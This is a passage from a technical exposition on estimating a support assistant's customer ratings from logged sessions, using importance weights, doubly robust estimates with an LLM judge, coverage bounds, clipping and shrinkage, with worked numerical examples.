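| 50 | 1.6 | 1,216 | 1,903 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 273 | 1,638 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.1 | 736 |

An ordinary support session might have five replies of 200 tokens, or 1,000 tokens in total. The effective sample size of an actual sample is at least 1, so a value of 0.1 means that 2,000 sessions are far too few for the variance formula to describe what the company will see. In the two-token example, a typical session of 1,000 tokens has a weight of about 0.007. About one session in 1,300 has a weight above roughly 150, and these sessions hold half of the total weight. The company would expect one or two of them among its 2,000, and the estimate would depend heavily on their ratings. Clipping the largest weights would make the estimate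 steadier but add some bias.

The differences between versions may be concentrated in a few tokens. If nine tokens in ten are certain under both versions and the squared ratio averages 1.1 for the rest, the average squared weight after 200 tokens is 6.7, almost the same as before. Versions can diverge quickly. When Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on text from a frozen copy of the initial model, the effective sample size of the ratios fell below half after 11 updates. A newer model with a rewritten system prompt, like the support company's, will probably differ much more.

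### Weighting choices instead of tokens

The weights stay much smaller if the company treats each reply as a choice among a few options, such as which tool to call or whether to answer briefly. Let $c_t$ be the option that reply $t$ represents. The probability of the reply splits into two parts,

$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\kappa(c_t\mid h_t)\,\nu(a_t\mid h_t,c_t),$$

where $\kappa$ chooses the option and $\nu$ writes the text. If both versions write the text in the same way once they have chosen, $\nu$ cancels from the weight. Only the ratio of the $\kappa$ terms remains, with one factor per reply. With option probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55 as above, five replies give an average squared weight of 1.05, whether they contain fifty tokens or five thousand.

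Coarse choices don't guarantee small weights. If the old version picks an option with probability 0.2 at every turn and the new version picks it with probability 0.8, the squared ratio averages 3.25 per turn. Over five turns the average grows to 363, so 2,000 sessions have an effective sample size of 5.5.

The company can also estimate these probabilities without log-probabilities. At a given point in a logged session, it can have each version write 100 replies and count how many represent each option. If the true probability is 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the weight could easily be off by 20%. Ozolcer and Bae, whose log did not contain the probabilities, fitted classifiers to predict them. When a language model clicks through a website, many different texts can lead to the same click, and the exact probability of the click is the sum of the probabilities of all those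 texts.

Coarse weights require that the two versions differ only in their choices. The support company's new version uses a different model, so its wording differs as well. Coarse weights would then estimate the value of a hybrid that makes the new version's choices in the old version's words. If customers give 4.5 stars to the old version's request for the order number but only 4.2 to the new version's curter one, weighting the ratings alone would overestimate the new version's value by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 stars.

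The doubly robust estimate is less exposed to this error, because the judge has read the new version's actual replies. If $\pi_h$ is the hybrid, the expected value of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}[Y-g]$, so

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}[Y-g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y-g].$$

This formula follows from the earlier derivations and assumes that real customers produced all the sessions. The bias disappears if the judge scores the curt request 0.3 stars lower, as customers do, and remains in full if the judge misses the difference. Coarse weights thus correct the judge's errors about choices but not its errors about wording, which must be the same for both versions to avoid bias.

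### When users choose the model

So far, the company has decided which version answers each customer. Suppose instead that the support page lets customers choose between a fast assistant and a thorough one. Half of all customers are impatient, and 80% of these choose the fast assistant, compared with 20% of the patient ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, impatient customers rate the fast assistant 0.5 and the thorough one 0.4, while patient customers rate them 0.7 and 0.8. Each assistant would average 0.6 if everyone used it, but in the logs the fast one averages 0.54 and the thorough one 0.72.

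Importance weights do not remove this confounding. If the company uses the thorough assistant's own logs to estimate that assistant's value for all customers, every reply ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0.72. The correct weight would also include each customer's probability of choosing the thorough assistant. That probability depends on patience, which the log doesn't record.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment can solve the problem for single replies. Let $x$ be the context, $a$ the model, $m$ its output, and $r^\star(x,m)$ the average rating of that output in the experiment. The value of model $a$ in context $x$ is then

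$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\bigl[r^\star(x,m)\bigr],$$

and averaging over contexts gives the value of the model. Here $p_{\text{sim}}$ stands for rerunning the model on a stored context, with no simulated user involved. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Rerunning a model reproduces the outputs it would give in use, and the experiment covers those outputs.
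- A user in a given context would rate a given output the same way in the logs, in the experiment and after release.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits have no influence on the output.
- The contexts in the experiment are representative of those the company cares about.

Random assignment means that patient and impatient users get each model equally often in a given context. By the fourth assumption, they also get each output equally often, so differences in ratings between outputs are due to the outputs and not the users. The proof doesn't use the confounded logs, which can make the estimate of $r^\star$ more precise but can't replace the experiment.

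Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the result to a single round because the fourth assumption can fail in longer sessions. For example, an impatient customer may write a curt second message, and the assistant's next reply responds to it. The output then depends on the customer's impatience, a hidden trait, even when the opening context and the model are fixed.

The restriction may matter more for generating sessions than for scoring them. If the company assigns models at random and the models' responses depend only on the transcript, hidden traits enter the session probabilities in the same way under every model, as in the earlier factorisation. Average ratings of complete sessions from the experiment would therefore still apply across models, but generating the sessions would again require a user simulator. The paper does not prove this extension.

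A randomised experiment also provides residuals with known weights, but the correction is noisy when the experiment is small. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on summaries from 20 systems, rated by a language-model judge, and created the confounded logs by resampling. Random assignment among 20 systems gives each relevant rating a weight of 20. For a predictor trained only on confounded logs, adding the correction from 800 randomised ratings reduced the typical error of the estimated values from 0.048 to 0.031. For a predictor trained only on 100 randomised ratings, about five per system, the correction raised the error from 0.109 to 0.250.

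### When only some users rate

Because rating is voluntary, the correction also has to divide by the chance of a rating. Let $O_i$ be 1 if session $i$ has a rating and 0 otherwise, and let $e(s)$ be the probability that a session like $s$ gets one. The correction term becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{e(s_i)}\,w(s_i)\bigl(Y_i-g(s_i)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is all 10,000 logged sessions. If every session had the same 20% chance of a rating, this would be about the same as the earlier average over 2,000 rated sessions.

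Suppose 8,000 sessions solved the customer's problem and 2,000 failed, and 1,000 of each have ratings. The judge scores the successes correctly but the failures 0.3 too high. With importance weights of 1 for simplicity, the average residual over the rated sessions is −0.15, because failures make up half of those sessions but only a fifth of all sessions. Dividing each residual by the session's chance of being rated (0.125 for successes, 0.5 for failures) and averaging over all 10,000 sessions gives −0.06, the correct value.

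As before, $e$ may depend only on recorded information, and it must never be zero. Customers who close the window before the end never see the request for a rating, so weighting cannot recover their ratings. The company would need to reach some of them another way, such as by email.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) combines a weight for missing ratings with one for a change of population. Its estimate is valid if either a model that predicts human ratings or a model of the weights is good enough. The rating model's inputs include scores from a judge that simulates a rater with a given background, such as a certain age and level of education. The estimate can still be valid when these scores are poor.

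The rating model and the weights are good enough if the product of their errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the sample size $N$ grows. Both can be fairly inaccurate if both improve at a moderate rate. The proof also assumes that a given kind of rater would judge a given text the same way in both populations.

Guerdan and colleagues don't use the probabilities of replies at all. They turn each text into a short list of numbers that summarises its content, and learn the weights by comparing the two sets of texts. One could estimate the population ratio $w$ and the chance of a rating $e$ separately and divide, but small errors in $e$ then cause large errors in the result. They instead look for the function $\alpha$ that minimises

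$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[O\,\alpha(s)^2\bigr]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\alpha(s)\bigr].$$

For each $s$, this means minimising $e\alpha^2-2w\alpha$, which is smallest at $\alpha=w/e$, the combined weight. The method, known as the Riesz loss, does not require $w$ and $e$ separately.

They tested it on three datasets, varying the shift in population, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the judge. One dataset was fully synthetic. PRISM supplied 1,000 real conversations, with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters. DICES supplied 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each. The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average rating:

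| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of the available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Recalibrated prediction-powered inference | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, $w$ and $e$ estimated separately | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, combined weight learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings, even the best method had coverage below 95%, and the doubly robust estimate with separately estimated weights did worse than prediction-powered inference. Coverage was higher with the better judge, GPT-5, whose scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, than with GPT-4o mini, whose scores had a correlation of 0.23.

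These results apply only partly to the support company. The populations in the study differed in their topics and raters, whereas the company is changing the assistant. Each rated item was a single exchange from a longer dialogue. Guerdan and colleagues chose rates of missing ratings to match those in practice, citing 15.4% for DICES and 6.9% for PRISM, but the company is missing 80% of its ratings. Learning the weights from text would also require sessions with the new version, and before release the customers in those sessions are simulated. The weights would then partly reflect how simulated customers write, and could be largest for real customers who write like them.

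## When the judge lowers variance and when its bias takes over

Correct weights make the doubly robust estimate unbiased, but the company computes it only once, and the likely error of that one estimate depends on its variance. A judge can raise this variance as well as lower it. If the weights vary too much, the company gets a smaller error by dropping the correction and reporting the judge's average, even though that average is biased.

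### The variance of the session-level estimate

If the $m$ simulated sessions and the $n$ rated ones are independent, the variances of the two parts of the session-level estimate add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{session}})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(g(\tilde s)\bigr)}{m}+\frac1n\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2(Y-g)^2\bigr]-\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-g]\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

Simulating more sessions shrinks the variance from the judge scores, but only more ratings shrink the variance from the residuals. The residual variance uses squared weights, so a session with a weight of 10 counts 100 times as much as one with a weight of 1. If the simulated sessions start from the same first messages as the rated ones, the total variance also includes a covariance between the two parts, but it is usually small compared with the variance from the weighted residuals.

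A residual is large either because the judge is wrong about the average customer or because this particular customer was unusually strict or generous. A better judge only helps with the former. Writing $m(s)$ for the mean rating of session $s$, as before, we have

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2(Y-g)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid s)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2(m(s)-g(s))^2\bigr].$$

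Dudík and colleagues derive the same split for one-shot decisions and point out that noise in the ratings remains even if the predictor is perfect.

Suppose the new version always asks for the order number, and the old version did so in 20% of sessions. The sessions where the old version asked get a weight of 5, and the rest get zero. If the ratings have a noise variance of 0.09, the noise adds 0.2 × 25 × 0.09 = 0.45 to the variance of one weighted residual. A judge that is off by 0.1 adds another 0.2 × 25 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.04. Plain weighting subtracts no prediction from the ratings, so with a mean rating of 0.6, this second term is 0.2 × 25 × 0.36 − 0.36 = 1.44. The judge therefore reduces the total variance from 1.89 to 0.49, and a perfect judge would only reduce it to 0.45.

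### A constant is hard to beat

Plain weighting is a weak competitor, however. The error of self-normalised weighting is

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}-V(\pi)=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i w_i\bigl(Y_i-V(\pi)\bigr)}{\frac1n\sum_i w_i}.$$

Correct weights average 1, so in a large sample the denominator is close to 1 and the numerator gives nearly the whole error. This explains Jeunen and Gupta's result, since the numerator is also the error of a doubly robust estimate whose "judge" gives every session the score $V(\pi)$. Suppose the company has plenty of simulated sessions, and the judge's average error is small enough that its square doesn't matter. The judge then improves on self-normalised weighting only if

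$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2(Y-g)^2\bigr]<\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w^2(Y-V(\pi))^2\bigr].$$

Suppose customers rated all 10,000 logged sessions with a thumbs up (1) or a thumbs down (0), and 60% chose thumbs up. The ratings have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A calibrated judge accounts for 30% of this variance, leaving a residual variance of 0.168. The squared weights average 10, so the effective sample size is about 1,000. Assume also that the weights are independent of the ratings and judge scores, so the average of a weight term times a rating or score term is the product of their averages.

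| Method | Subtracted from each rating | Variance of one weighted term | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain weighting | 0 | 10 × 0.60 − 0.36 = 5.64 | 0.024 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.6, in effect | 10 × 0.24 = 2.40 | 0.0155 |
| Doubly robust | judge score | 10 × 0.168 = 1.68 | 0.013 |

With 10,000 simulated sessions, the judge scores add only 0.072/10,000 to the variance of the doubly robust estimate, whose standard error stays at 0.013. With 2,000 ratings instead of 10,000, the three standard errors are 0.053, 0.035 and 0.029.

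The constant accounts for about four fifths of the reduction in variance. The judge accounts for the rest, which is about as much as 4,300 additional ratings would provide.

The independence assumption can't be exactly right if one version is better than the other, because weights unrelated to the ratings would leave the average rating unchanged. But it is a reasonable approximation for free text, where much of the variation in the weights probably comes from wording that customers don't care about.

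In this setting, a calibrated judge whose scores have a correlation of $r$ with the ratings multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The judge in the example has $r = 0.55$ and reduces the standard error by 16%. A correlation of 0.85 would reduce it by 47%, and the best judge in the τ²-bench study had a rank correlation of that size with outside readers. But the best method that Wang and colleagues tried had a correlation of only 0.28 with users' ratings of their own whole sessions, which would reduce the standard error by 4%.

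Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimate on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Even with a fixed guess for each time step that ignored where the car was, the estimate was usually more accurate than plain and self-normalised weighting. In a sailing problem, however, the doubly robust estimate with a fitted model did no better than self-normalised weighting in two of four comparisons.

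A poor judge can make things worse. In the first clarifying example, the judge is 0.2 too high for clarifying sessions, which have a weight of 4, and 0.1 too high for the others, which have a weight of 0.25. Its errors add 0.2 × 16 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0625 × 0.01 − 0.18² = 0.096 to the variance of one term. The constant 0.66, the true policy value, adds only 0.006. Suppose the ratings also have a noise variance of 0.05 and the company has 2,000 of them:

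| Prediction | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| None (plain weighting) | 0.0256 |
| Raw judge score | 0.0114 |
| Constant 0.66 | 0.0092 |
| Perfect judge | 0.0090 |

The raw judge beats plain weighting easily, so a team that made only this comparison would conclude that the judge was helping.

The squared weights also determine which of the judge's errors matter. Clarifying sessions are a fifth of the log but have 98% of the total squared weight. A judge could be accurate on the other four fifths and score well on ordinary tests on the logs, yet barely improve this estimate.

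### Scaling the judge's scores

A judge can rank sessions well and still leave more residual variance than a constant if its scores are too far apart. In the thumbs example, suppose the judge doubled each score's distance from 0.6. The scores would then have a variance of 0.288 and a covariance of 0.144 with the ratings. The residual variance would be 0.24 − 2 × 0.144 + 0.288 = 0.24, the same as with a constant. Tripling the original distances would raise it to 0.456.

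The company can correct the spread by replacing $g$ with

$$g_\lambda(s)=\beta+\lambda\bigl(g(s)-\beta\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is a rough guess at the policy value. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the constant, and setting it to 1 gives the original judge. Every $\lambda$ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, since $g_\lambda$ is just another judge. The variance is a quadratic function of $\lambda$, and it is smallest at

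$$\lambda^\star=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\bigl(w(Y-\beta),\,w(g-\beta)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}\bigl(w(g-\beta)\bigr)+\frac{n}{m}\mathrm{Var}_\pi(g)}.$$

If the weights are independent of everything else and both ratings and scores average $\beta$, this becomes

$$\lambda^\star=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_{\text{eff}}/m}.$$

The first fraction is the slope of a regression of ratings on judge scores. With many simulated sessions, the unscaled judge gives lower variance than the constant only if this slope is above one half. The second fraction reduces $\lambda$ when there are few simulated sessions, because their average score is then noisy too.

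For the calibrated judge in the thumbs example, the slope is 1 and the best $\lambda$ is 1/1.1 = 0.91, which improves the standard error by less than 1%. For the judge with doubled distances, the best $\lambda$ is 0.45, which recovers nearly all the lost precision. Scaling therefore mostly helps when the calibration is wrong, or when the calibration fits the old version's typical sessions but not the heavily weighted ones.

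The company should estimate $\lambda$ on sessions other than the ones it corrects, as with any other tuning of the judge. If a few sessions have most of the weight, the estimate of $\lambda$ will also depend on those few.

Xiang and colleagues describe PPI++, a variant of prediction-powered inference that multiplies the judge's scores by a similar factor. Without importance weights, however, changing the factor also changes the estimate's expected value, which approaches the old version's average rating as the factor approaches zero.

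### When the judge alone is more accurate

The variance of the judge-only estimate does not depend on the logging policy or on the noise in the ratings. Dudík and colleagues note that neither method is better in general. They expected the direct method's bias to be the larger problem when the logging probabilities are well known, but they were considering one-shot decisions among a modest number of actions.

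Let $b$ be the judge's average error over the new version's sessions, and suppose for now that simulated customers behave like real ones. Both estimates contain the same average of judge scores, so the difference between them is that one keeps the squared bias $b^2$ and the other replaces it with the variance of the correction term. If the weights are independent of the residuals, this variance is approximately $\sigma_R^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $\sigma_R^2$ is the residual variance. The judge-only estimate therefore has the lower expected squared error when

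$$n_{\text{eff}}<\frac{\sigma_R^2}{b^2}.$$

With the residual variance of 0.168 and a bias of 0.05, the crossover is at an effective sample size of about 67. For 10,000 rated sessions, this corresponds to an average squared weight of 149. If each reply multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, sessions reach this value between the twelfth and thirteenth reply. The crossover for other biases and for 2,000 ratings is as follows:

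| Judge's bias | Effective sample size at the crossover | Longest session for which the correction pays, 10,000 ratings | The same, 2,000 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 420 | 7 replies | 3 replies |
| 0.05 | 67 | 12 replies | 8 replies |
| 0.10 | 17 | 15 replies | 11 replies |

Collecting five times as many ratings only extends the useful range by about four replies, since the weights grow exponentially with length.

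A factor of 1.5 per reply is also optimistic for free text. In the earlier example where the squared token ratio averaged 1.01, one 200-token reply multiplied the average squared weight by 7.3. At that rate, a judge with a bias of 0.05 is the better choice after two replies, even with 10,000 ratings. The factor of 1.5 is more realistic for weights on a few discrete choices.

This rule is hard to use because the company doesn't know $b$. The correction term estimates $-b$, but at the crossover its standard error is as large as $b$, and a standard test at the 5% level would detect the bias only 17% of the time. So if the company drops the correction because it is statistically insignificant, it has learned very little about whether the judge is biased.

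A lower squared error also doesn't make the judge-only estimate's confidence interval trustworthy. At the crossover, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased and has an interval of roughly ±0.10. With 10,000 simulated sessions, the judge-only estimate has an interval of ±0.005 but is wrong by 0.05, so the interval almost never contains the policy value. If the company has to choose a version today and will never learn more, it should prefer the estimate with the smaller squared error. But to find out whether it can rule out a serious drop in ratings, it should use the doubly robust interval despite its width, because that interval is centered on an unbiased estimate.

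Simulated customers complicate the comparison. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which they raise the average judge score, $J_{\text{sim}}-J_{\text{real}}$ in the earlier notation. The session-level correction removes $b$ but leaves $\delta$, so the judge-only estimate has the lower squared error when

$$b^2+2b\delta<\frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Suppose the judge's scores are 0.05 too high, but the simulated customers are difficult enough to lower scores by 0.03. The judge-only estimate is then 0.02 too high. Correcting the judge leaves the estimate 0.03 too low, and more ratings will not reduce that error, so the judge-only estimate is more accurate at any sample size. If the simulated customers instead raised scores by 0.03, the two errors would add up, and the correction would improve accuracy as long as the effective sample size was above about 31.

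### When the log misses the sessions that matter

The formulas above describe the average over many repetitions. If the policies are far apart, a single sample can look nothing like that average.

Suppose one logged session in 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of zero. The weights average 1, as they should, and the estimate is unbiased. But with 200 logged sessions, there is a 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% chance that all of them have zero weight. The correction term is then zero, and the doubly robust estimate equals the judge-only estimate, including its bias.

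In the other 18% of samples, at least one weighted session appears, and its residual is multiplied by 1,000/200 = 5. If the customer in that session gave a thumbs down where the judge predicted 0.65, the correction is −3.25, even though outcomes range only from 0 to 1. These extreme values make the estimator unbiased, but the company will probably never see one and wouldn't believe it if it did.

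The usual standard error does not reveal the problem. In 82% of samples, every weighted residual is zero, so their sample variance is also zero, and the company would report the judge's average with a narrow interval. The effective sample size can also mislead. If the common sessions had a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, the 200 weights would usually all be equal, and the formula would give an effective sample size of 200. The average weight would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.001 instead of 1.

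In *OTROPE*, Xiang and colleagues prove a general version of this result as their Proposition 2. Suppose no residual is larger than $C$ in absolute value. Suppose also that the average weight in the sample is at most $a$ with probability at least $1-d$, and that the judge-only estimate is wrong by at least $b$ with probability at least $1-d$. Then, with probability at least $1-2d$,

$$\bigl|\hat V_{\text{DR}}-V(\pi)\bigr|\ \ge\ b-Ca.$$

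The correction is at most $C$ times the average weight, so if that average is nearly zero, the correction is too small to remove the judge's error.

The proposition also gives a lower bound on the variance. Since the average weight has an expected value of 1 but is nearly always below $a$, it must be very large in the remaining cases, and its square must average at least $(1-a)^2/d$. In the example with 200 logs, $a$ is 0 and $d$ is 0.18, so this bound is 5.5, close to the exact value of 6.0. To turn it into a statement about the estimate, Xiang and colleagues assume that every residual lies between a positive number $c$ and $C$. They also assume that the covariance between the judge-only estimate and the correction is at most $\kappa<1/2$ times the variance of the correction. The result is

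$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{DR}})\ \ge\ (1-2\kappa)\left[\frac{c^2(1-a)^2}{d}-C^2\right].$$

The variance bound assumes positive residuals, which means that the judge underrates every session. No calibrated judge does this, and the researchers had to lower all their predictor's scores by 20 points to check the bound in a simulation. The error bound doesn't need this assumption, because its proof uses only the size of the residuals.

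The lower bound on the error was checked with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled samples, exact weights and 200 repetitions at each of five levels of shift. At the two smallest shifts, the bound was negative and therefore uninformative. At the third, the average weight was at most 0.18 in 95% of repetitions, the bound was 5.0 and the smallest error was 6.1. At the largest shift, the weights had vanished, and the bound and the smallest error were both 11.4. The proposition is therefore not useful as an early warning, because its bound is informative only after a collapse has happened.

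Their toy example, which has the same sample sizes, shows that a collapsed estimate can look stable. At the second level of shift, the doubly robust estimate had an average error of 6.4, and its errors had a standard deviation of 16.3 across repetitions. At the fourth level, the average error rose to 9.9 while the standard deviation fell to 0.02. A team that judged the estimate by its stability would therefore have trusted it most at the fourth level, where it had failed completely.

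Dudík and colleagues prove an error bound that holds at every sample size, provided that no weight exceeds $M$. One term in the bound is $2(1+M)\ln(2/\epsilon)/n$, where $n$ is the number of rated sessions and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails. With a maximum weight of 1,000, 200 sessions and $\epsilon$ = 0.05, this term allows an error of 37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 148,000 rated sessions. They expect the bound to be too loose in most applications, but the number of sessions does have to be much larger than the largest weight, as the bound implies.

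### What no judge can remove

Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum standard error from how often the old version produces the kind of text that the new version typically writes. They call it the coverage-limited efficiency bound. Let $\mathcal T$ be a set of sessions that are typical of the new version, $\alpha$ the share of the new version's sessions in that set, and $\beta_0$ the share of the old version's sessions in it. Then

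$$\mathrm{SE}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_{\mathcal T}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta_0\,n}}\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathcal T}^2$ is the smallest noise variance of the ratings for any session in the set. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two versions distribute their sessions within $\mathcal T$, and it is zero if they distribute them identically.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the set contains 90% of the new version's sessions, $\chi^2$ is zero, and the company has 2,000 ratings. If the set also contains 90% of the old version's sessions, the standard error is at least 0.006. This lower bound rises to 0.014 if the set contains 19% of the old version's sessions, 0.06 if it contains 1%, and 0.19 if it contains 0.1%.

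Landesberg and Narayan state the lower bound for estimators that weight the outcomes directly, but it also applies to the correction term, however good the judge is. Their proof uses only the noise that remains in a rating once the text is known, and subtracting a judge score from the rating doesn't change that noise.

Landesberg and Narayan use the bound to explain why weighting performed poorly in their experiments despite a high effective sample size. Their explanation needs qualifying, because the proof also implies that, with correct weights and a large sample, the effective sample size can't exceed $n\beta_0/\alpha^2$, so good overlap on this measure rules out poor coverage. A high value alongside poor coverage means either that someone has altered the weights, as Landesberg and Narayan had done to stabilise them, or that the sample happens to contain none of the heavily weighted sessions.

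Coverage also explains only part of the loss of precision. For the three policies that differed from the old one, 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell in the typical set. This coverage alone multiplies the minimum standard error by 1.3 to 2.1, but the paper reports total factors of 24 to 61. If these are the product of the two penalties in the formula, most of the loss comes from the mismatch within the set.

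Landesberg and Narayan also argue that coverage shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, even if the weights are exact. They only sketch a proof but support it with a simulation. For medium and large shifts, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400, and the error of weighting grew 20- to 50-fold. However, the simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so a weight for that token alone would have given an unbiased estimate whose variance did not grow with length. The simulation shows what happens when the weights include text that doesn't affect the ratings. A real conversation will be somewhere between this case and one where every word matters.

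Jiang and Li's lower bound, which the turn-by-turn form reaches with perfect predictions, shows where the remaining variance comes from. Let $v^\star(h_t)$ be the true expected rating of a session that has reached transcript $h_t$, if the new version writes the remaining replies. For a complete session, $v^\star(h_{T+1})=m(s)$. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}\bigl(v^\star(h_1)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}^2\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(v^\star(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\bigr)+w(s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid s)\right].$$

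The variance inside the sum comes from what real users write next, and the last term comes from how they rate a finished session. The bound multiplies both by squared weights.

The reason is in the last step of the proof. Suppose the new version reaches a certain transcript and reply with probability $p_1$, and the old version reached it with probability $p_0$. The log then contains about $np_0$ such sessions. If the expected rating varies with the user's next step, with variance $\sigma^2$, its average over these sessions has variance $\sigma^2/(np_0)$. The policy value weights this average by $p_1$, so the average adds $p_1^2\sigma^2/(np_0)$ to the variance of the estimate. This equals the squared weight $(p_1/p_0)^2$ times $\sigma^2$, multiplied by the probability $p_0$ of such a session in the log and divided by $n$.

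The bound does not depend on the judge's accuracy because it covers estimators that are unbiased however users behave. With a perfect judge and a perfect simulator, the company could skip the logs and get the right answer with almost no variance, but this judge-only estimate is unbiased only if the judge happens to be right. An estimate that stays unbiased when the judge is wrong has to include the remaining variance.

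In the earlier example, the new version always asks for the order number, the old version asked half the time, and 70% of customers supply it when asked. Their sessions get an average rating of 0.74, and the others get 0.34. The customers' choice therefore adds a variance of 0.4² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.034 to the ratings. Suppose the ratings of finished sessions also have a noise variance of 0.05. Half of the logged sessions have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the squared weights average 2, and the lower bound is 2 × (0.034 + 0.05) = 0.17. With 2,000 rated sessions, no unbiased estimate can have a standard error below 0.009. Showing the new version to 1,000 real customers would give the same precision.

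The session-level form can have a lower variance than this bound because it is biased. In the same example, with the imperfect judge and simulator, its variance is 0.106/$n$, compared with 0.193/$n$ for the turn-by-turn form. But its bias is 0.08, so it has the lower squared error only if the company has fewer than 14 rated sessions.

The variance that the turn-by-turn form adds may matter even less in long sessions. If each reply multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, the bound multiplies the uncertainty about a customer's response to the first reply by 1.5, but the noise in the rating after twelve replies by 130. Unless customers' late messages change the expected rating a lot, most of the variance comes from the final rating, which both forms multiply by the full session's weight.

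## Limiting or replacing the weights

The company doesn't have to choose between correcting the judge in full and not correcting it at all. It can keep the form of the doubly robust estimate and replace each weight $w$ with a smaller one, $\hat w$:

$$\hat V_{\hat w}=\hat V_{\text{judge}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_i\bigl(Y_i-g(s_i)\bigr).$$

Setting $\hat w=w$ gives the doubly robust estimate, and setting $\hat w=0$ gives the judge-only estimate. For weights in between, a fraction $1-\hat w/w$ of the judge's error about each session stays in the estimate, by the earlier formula for inexact weights. If the company cuts a session's weight from 3 to 1, for example, two thirds of the judge's error about that session remains. Because correct weights average 1, this fraction averages $1-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat w]$ over the new version's sessions. This average is the share of the evaluation left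 to the judge, and the company can estimate it by subtracting the average reduced weight from 1. The bias is at most this share times the judge's largest error.

### Clipping

Clipping sets a limit $\lambda$ and uses $\hat w=\min(w,\lambda)$. Suppose the judge-only estimate is 0.80 and the company has just five rated sessions, listed here by judge score:

| Judge score | Human rating | Residual | Weight | Weighted residual |
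| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 | 3.0 | −0.900 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.3 | −0.030 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.0 | −0.200 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 0.6 | +0.060 |

One session supplies most of the correction. As the limit falls, its influence shrinks and the estimate moves towards 0.80:

| Clipping limit | Share left to the judge | Correction | Estimate |
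| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.21 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The estimate doesn't always move in one direction as the limit falls. If the heavy session had a positive residual and the other residuals were negative on balance, the estimate could move past 0.80 and then back.

The limit on the weights should rise as the number of ratings grows. In the first clarifying example, the weights were 4 and 0.25. Clipping them at 2 leaves a bias of 0.08, the same as when the company used 2 by mistake. If the noise variance is 0.05, clipping also reduces the variance of one weighted residual from 0.26 to 0.065. Clipping is therefore worthwhile only if the company has fewer than about 30 ratings. With 2,000 ratings, the bias would be seven times the standard error of the unclipped estimate.

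An ordinary confidence interval around a clipped estimate doesn't account for the bias from clipping. The company can widen the interval on each side by the share left to the judge times the largest error it considers plausible for the clipped sessions. In the clarifying example, these are 0.4 and 0.2, so the interval extends by 0.08 on each side.

### Shrinkage

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive clipping from a pessimistic view of the predictor, which is the judge in our setting. If all we know is that scores and ratings lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w-\hat w]$, and the variance is at most about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat w^2]/n$. To trade one bound against the other, they minimise

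$$2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w-\hat w]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat w^2].$$

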